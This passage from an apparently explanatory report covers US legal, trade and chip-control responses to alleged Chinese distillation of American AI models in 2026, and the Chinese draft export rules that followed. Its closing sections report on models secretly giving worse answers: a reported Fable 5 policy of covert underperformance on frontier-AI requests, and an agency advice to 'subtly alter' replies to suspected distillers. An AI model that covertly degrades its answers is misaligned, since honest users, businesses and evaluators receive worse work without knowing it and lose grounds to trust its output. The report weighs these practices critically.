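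The false names and payment details could also support a charge of wire fraud, which requires a lie told to obtain money or property. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant intended to cause a financial loss, so a company could not defend itself just by saying that it had paid for its tokens. But prosecutors would have to persuade a court that access to Claude counts as property and, if a reseller had opened the accounts, link the lie to the AI company.

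Criminal charges under any of these laws would be hard to enforce against people in China, as Just Security points out, but they would still make travel risky for those charged. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) mentions Xu Zewei, an alleged Chinese hacker whom Italian police arrested while he was on holiday in Milan. Italy has since extradited him to the United States.

### Export controls

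Export controls cover goods, software and technical information sent abroad. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, so a reply from Claude to someone in Hangzhou would normally need no licence. In June 2026 the department went further and temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a Chinese company could hardly have broken that order, because Anthropic had switched both models off.

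The controls apply much more clearly to chips. If Moonshot AI obtained restricted Nvidia servers, as the White House alleges, someone may have broken export law regardless of where K3's training data came from.

### US lists and bans in September 2026

The government can punish a company without proving theft. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. American suppliers then need licences to sell to that company, which the department often refuses. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. A ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect in June 2026, and from June 2027 it will also cover buying their products through others.

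| Company | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Approved for listing in 2025 but not added | No known listing; members of Congress asked for one in December 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | No known listing | No known listing |
| Alibaba | No known listing | Listed; suing to be removed |
| MiniMax | No known listing | No known listing |
| StepFun | No known listing | No known listing |
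| Z.AI | Listed since January 2025 | No known listing |

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Listing might not have hurt DeepSeek much. Z.AI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier, though it was on the list throughout. Just Security notes that listed companies can rent computing power abroad or set up new subsidiaries.

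Bans on government use mostly concern DeepSeek. Texas barred its app from state devices in January 2025, and New York, Virginia and the Australian government followed within weeks. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI off its systems. Governments adopted the early bans to keep official data from reaching China, so those bans are not findings that DeepSeek was guilty of copying.

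### No sanctions for distillation, but new limits on chips

President Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, just over two weeks after the advisory. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, by two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that this pushed the dispute over technology restrictions into the next round of talks.

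Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, that the United States had not added any of the companies to its Entity List over distillation. No such listing or sanction is known to have followed by early December.

The Commerce Department instead restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres, through a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule requires new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers. The rule applies whether or not a company distilled any model. Uren had complained in the spring that the White House's plan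 against distillation left out chip controls, which he considered the most effective tool available.

The chip rule could hurt the six more than a listing would. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it and released only the smaller GLM-5.4 that month. An anonymous source said that American safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the launch of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

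Congress has also made more progress on chips than on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government assess attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. It would also authorise sanctions and additions to the Entity List, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

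The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill in principle but says its definition of model extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Each provider writes its own terms, so a private company could decide what counts as an attack. In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered an amendment that calls ordinary distillation "a legitimate research method" and separates it from the attacks the bill targets (House Rules Committee, 2026).

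By contrast, three bills on chips were close to becoming law in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

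The House committees' November report covered both copying and Americans' use of Chinese models. Investigators had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. They also find that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, a practice that better checks on fake accounts would not necessarily stop.

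### China's draft controls on exporting AI

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or API. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to run such a model in Singapore, but not to serve customers there from a data centre in China.

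Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so foreigners could keep using the weights of K3 or GLM-5.3. Access to new releases is less certain, because the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports but officials could still refuse a license. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

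The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the draft did not end open releases. But the draft weakens the ministry's earlier argument that Chinese companies offer their models to everyone, because the government would decide which of the strongest models they may offer.

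### What American developers did

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, months before the advisory, that the three companies were sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj recommends a narrow legal exemption for this kind of cooperation.

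Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their protection of hidden reasoning in the autumn, and Anthropic told its customers how its change would affect them. The change broke some honest developers' software that edits earlier messages in a conversation, and they had to rewrite it. In the meantime, they could choose to have Claude's old reasoning removed, but Claude might then use many more tokens.

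### Altering replies in secret

The agencies also advised American developers to "subtly alter" their replies to suspected distillers so that the copied data would be less useful. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5. According to the system card, quoted by Willison, the model would secretly become less effective at requests related to developing frontier AI, such as building pretraining software or designing AI chips. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, or fine-tuning a small number of its parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After many researchers protested in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy.

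That hidden safeguard was not aimed at distillation, and the same system card says that users would be able to see Fable 5's measures against distillation. Three months later, the agencies recommended keeping such measures secret from suspected distillers, although Anthropic had just abandoned that kind of secrecy for AI researchers.

Secrecy does have a practical advantage. If a provider openly refuses a request, the distiller knows it has been caught, and the agencies say the six companies' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. If the provider keeps replying but makes the replies slightly worse, the distiller wastes money and may spoil its training set before it notices. Publishing the exact method would help the distiller filter out the bad replies.

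But the companies may be better than honest customers at noticing deliberately weakened answers. According to the advisory, they already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A small business that asks Claude to fix its billing software probably has no such checks, and could put a weakened answer into use.

Even an accurate detector could flag many innocent users, because distillers are a small minority. If 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other accounts would flag 4,750 distiller accounts and 4,975 innocent ones.

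Researchers who test models would be at particular risk, because they send thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill, which Anthropic treats as a sign of distillation. Altered replies would make their published measurements wrong. Someone who is openly refused can complain, prove who they are or switch to another model, but a customer who unknowingly pays for worse answers will probably just conclude that the model is bad.
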